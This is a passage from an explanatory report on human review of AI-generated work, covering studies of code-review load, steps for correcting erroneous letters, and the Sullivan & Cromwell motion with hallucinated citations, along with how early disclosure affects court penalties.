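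Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as courts and patent offices. The supplier has more control because it can limit how many drafts its own model writes.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have the best data on what happens to review when AI raises output. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the number submitted per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level,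 but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that went through commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved mainly because it sent fewer changes through commented review.

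These figures only partly support Naito's claim. They imply that about four times as many pull requests received no human comment, but because total volume tripled, the number that received one also rose by about two-thirds. An approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness either, since the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

Naito and colleagues found no visible collapse in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately more bug fixes. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer caught, or human reviews may never have prevented many such failures. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, so the results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The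 total number of failures can also rise while the rate stays flat. They estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer reversed about 1.4 times as many changes as before adopting AI.

Other studies also find little review, mostly in open-source projects. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human involvement. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for code written both with and without AI. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that having AI review the code as well eliminates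 reviewers' difficulty in keeping up.

The finding by He and colleagues about reviewers probably also applies to letters and briefs, because people short of time will skim a letter as readily as a pull request. The reassuring result about quality applies much less well, because programmers can run automated tests before they merge a change, a faulty change often breaks something, and they can usually reverse it. No test shows that a letter has left out a deadline, and nobody can unsend it. For this reason, Naito's argument excludes work that a machine can check, so flat reversal rates in software don't refute his argument about court filings.

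When the supplier's volume doubles from 200 letters a day to 400, its reviewers can check half of them for six minutes each or all of them for three. If 2% of letters contain an error and a six-minute check catches 35% of errors, checking a random half stops 1.4 errors a day. Checking all 400 stops more only if three-minute checks catch more than 17.5% of errors. If the supplier can identify a riskier half that contains three-quarters of the errors, and reviewers check that half instead, the threshold rises to about 26%.

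The supplier can plant errors in the text to test which review speed is better. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 35% catch rate from a 17.5% one, it would need to plant about 100 errors at each speed, such as ten for each of ten reviewers.

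## Correcting unverified output after release

Some errors will reach readers even when the reviewers are good. Suppose the electricity supplier approves a standard paragraph that explains the refund rule but leaves out the one-year deadline for claims. The paragraph goes into 200 letters a day. After 15 working days, a customer complains that she waited for her money and lost her right to it. By then, 3,000 customers have received the same paragraph.

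### Seven steps

1. Stop further use. The supplier removes the paragraph from the template and holds any letters still in the queue. If it spends a week investigating first, another 1,000 customers will get the wrong letter.
2. Preserve the drafts and prompts, along with the documents attached, the approval record and the version sent. Someone should do this before anyone fixes the template. Otherwise the supplier may never learn whether the model dropped the deadline, a clerk cut it to save space or the model had only half the rule to work from. Each of these needs a different remedy.
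3. Recheck the whole text, then everything else from the same author, tool or template. The customer complained about one omission, but the paragraph may also promise the wrong payment date. A supplier that checks only the deadline may have to write to the same 3,000 people twice.
4. Tell everyone who relied on the text. A customer who doesn't know about the deadline can't meet it.
5. Issue a corrected version with a list of changes. Without the list, readers have to compare two versions line by line, and anyone who notices a silent replacement will suspect a cover-up.
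6. Repair the losses. If the supplier doesn't pay customers who missed the deadline because of its letter, they bear the cost of its mistake.
7. Change the control that failed, and test the change. If the reviewer saw only the first line of the rule, she needs the whole rule on her screen. Telling her to be more careful would leave the next template just as likely to go wrong.

Notifying the customer, the fourth step, sometimes has to come first. If the supplier has told a customer on a ventilator that a power cut won't affect her, someone should phone her before anyone looks for the prompt. In less urgent cases, the supplier can still send a first notice before it finishes rechecking, as long as it tells the customer that the recheck is still under way.

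Once the supplier has used the approval records to identify who received the paragraph, it can write first to customers whose bills are almost a year old. It may be tempted not to write at all, because it would keep £2,880 if 60 customers each lost a £48 refund. The manager whose budget pays the refunds therefore shouldn't decide whether to contact customers.

Deciding how far to extend the recheck is harder. After a lawyer's false citations came to light in the Alabama bankruptcy case, her firm looked for suspected hallucinations in her other filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. When one person broke the rules, it is sensible to start with that person's other work. If the fault lies in a template or a shared tool, a firm needs to check other people's work as well. A random sample of that work can show whether the problem has spread, and a single further error is a good reason to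 check the rest.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The firm represented liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of companies linked to the Prince Group. US prosecutors accuse the group's chairman of directing forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. The liquidators asked the New York court to protect the companies' US assets and to let the liquidators demand documents while it decided whether to recognise the foreign proceedings.

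Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found errors in the motion and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, a partner there, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, and he wrote to the judge on Saturday.

In its letter *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell admits that the motion contained AI hallucinations and that whoever prepared it had not followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's separate review of legal citations missed the false citations, along with other errors that seem to have been at least partly human.

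The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracked whether they had. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every AI answer and citation independently. But none of the safeguards in the letter would have physically stopped someone from filing an unchecked motion.

News reports differ on the number of errors. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports about 42 in the motion. The New York Times counted around three dozen in all, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. The schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries across six documents, but only 21 entries concern the motion. Some entries contain several corrections. The schedule doesn't mark which errors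 in the motion came from AI, so readers can't use it to count hallucinations.

Many of the corrections only change a page number. The motion gave wrong pages for one ruling, BYJU's Alpha, in four paragraphs. Other errors were more serious. The motion attributed a quotation about irreparable harm to the Soundview Elite ruling, and the firm replaced it with a paraphrase and corrected the citation's volume, page and year.

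The firm also claimed in the motion that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The opposing companies objected that the Code contains no such provision, and the firm deleted the claim. A list of changes is particularly useful here because it shows the judge that the firm has removed part of its legal argument as well as a few quoted words.

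The other 21 entries came from rechecking the rest of the firm's filings in the case. Sullivan & Cromwell described these errors as clerical or non-substantive, apart from one that confused a section of the Code with a procedural rule. The firm did not believe that AI had caused any of them, but gave no reason in its letter. One witness's declaration gave wrong subtitles for reports by the UN human rights office and Amnesty International. These errors resemble the wrong title in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, though a person can easily get a subtitle wrong too.

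Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm filed a corrected motion and a redline, a copy showing every change. The letter is weaker on the last two steps. In it, the firm apologizes but offers no payment, and says only that it is considering improvements to its training and review. More training seems unlikely to help much, since the lawyers with access to AI had already been told to verify everything. Requiring a copy of each cited case before anyone can file, as Judge Wingate's chambers now do for his draft orders, would address the failure more directly.

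Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April, the day after a hearing. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* doesn't mention the errors or impose a penalty. It cites Soundview Elite on a related point, using the reference the firm had corrected five days earlier. Glenn recognised the foreign proceedings on 11 June (Jakubowski, 2026). *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D.N.Y.) shows that Sullivan & Cromwell was still representing the liquidators. The clients therefore got what they asked for, whereas the client in Flycatcher lost its whole defence.

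A Boies Schiller partner took responsibility for "material citation errors" in a brief his team had used AI to prepare against the Church of Scientology, and asked to file a corrected version, according to ABA Journal's *Citation errors and hallucinated case turn up in Boies Schiller brief*. Earlier in 2026, the firm apologised for hallucinated content in a case against Amazon. Co-counsel at another firm had used the AI, and Boies Schiller's lawyers had failed to catch the error.

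### When the first explanation is wrong

Sullivan & Cromwell had a complete list of the errors within two days of Dietderich learning about them. Other organisations have explained an error before they understood it.

In 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave advice on barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The advice cited an earlier match that never took place. The force first gave a wrong explanation for the error, which turned out to have come from an AI assistant.

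A wrong explanation of an error can misdirect the recheck. Managers who think an employee misread a web page will probably look at that page and correct one sentence, but if they know that an AI assistant supplied the sentence, they have a reason to check everything else it supplied. The assurance in Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority that only one case was affected proved wrong, as did Deloitte's first account of its invented sources.

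The first explanation of an error can be wrong even if nobody is lying. An employee may have forgotten which tool she used, or may not realise that the answer at the top of a page of search results came from a language model. The manager who explains the error may have heard about it third-hand. Investigators should therefore check the saved prompts, browser history and document versions before relying on anyone's memory. These records are the best way to test the first explanation, which is another reason to preserve them early.

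The first notice can avoid the problem by leaving out the cause. An organisation can honestly write that a match never took place, that it has withdrawn the advice and that it doesn't yet know how the match got into it. It shouldn't say that this is the only error until somebody has checked the rest of the advice. Readers may find this unsatisfying, but the organisation won't have to retract the notice.

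### Does disclosure lower penalties?

The best evidence that candor reduces penalties comes from judges, such as those of the Fifth and Ninth Circuits who wrote that the lawyers before them might have received lighter penalties if they had been more candid. A lawyer was also evasive in the first New York appeal to end in sanctions for AI hallucinations. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that the lawyer demurred when one of the judges asked about "the elephant in the room", meaning the alleged fake citations.

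It is less clear how much a lawyer gains by coming forward early. Sullivan & Cromwell disclosed its errors in a letter to Glenn, who imposed no penalty, but his opinion doesn't discuss the errors, so it doesn't show whether the letter persuaded him. The firm also wrote to him only after its opponents had found the errors, when it could no longer hide them.

Judges may disagree about the same filing. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer had used false citations and quotations. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented, noting that the errors had made the judges' work harder, and wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. A judge who reasons like Hamilton will probably give most credit to a lawyer who admits the errors before the court has spent time on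 them, because a later apology shows honesty but doesn't save the judges the extra work.

Early disclosure can also reduce a penalty even when the court shows no leniency, because courts often order the lawyer to pay for the time the other side spent on the errors. If the other side's lawyers charge $500 an hour and need 60 hours to find and prove every error, the bill is $30,000. If they receive a complete list of the errors and need only six hours to verify it, the bill is $3,000. An incomplete list saves much less, because they still have to search the rest of the filing.

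Paying promptly also helps. The firm in the Alabama case paid $55,721.20 in fees without a contested hearing. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes what appears to be the Flycatcher case, in which the lawyer gave the people who had uncovered his false citations the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly. They had to ask the judge for an order, which presumably added to the bill.

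Charlotin's database can't show how much disclosure helps, because a lawyer who admits an error early and hears nothing more about it may never appear there. Researchers could instead search court records for corrected filings and letters like Dietderich's. They could note how soon each lawyer came forward, who found the errors and whether the lawyer disclosed all of them, then compare the penalties. They would need to compare similar errors, since lawyers may be quicker to admit a wrong page number than an invented case.

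The effect matters most when a lawyer finds an error that nobody else has noticed. Suppose admitting it would cost her $3,000, while a judge who caught her hiding it would fine her $15,000. If she thinks only about money, she will admit it only if she believes the chance of getting caught is at least 20%. If admitting it cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Lawyers have a duty to correct false statements to a court however unlikely they are to be caught, but some will be tempted to weigh the odds before deciding.

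A reasonable compromise between leniency and deterrence is to require a lawyer who voluntarily admits filing an unchecked brief to pay the other side's costs but no fine. She would still lose money, but usually less the sooner she admitted it.
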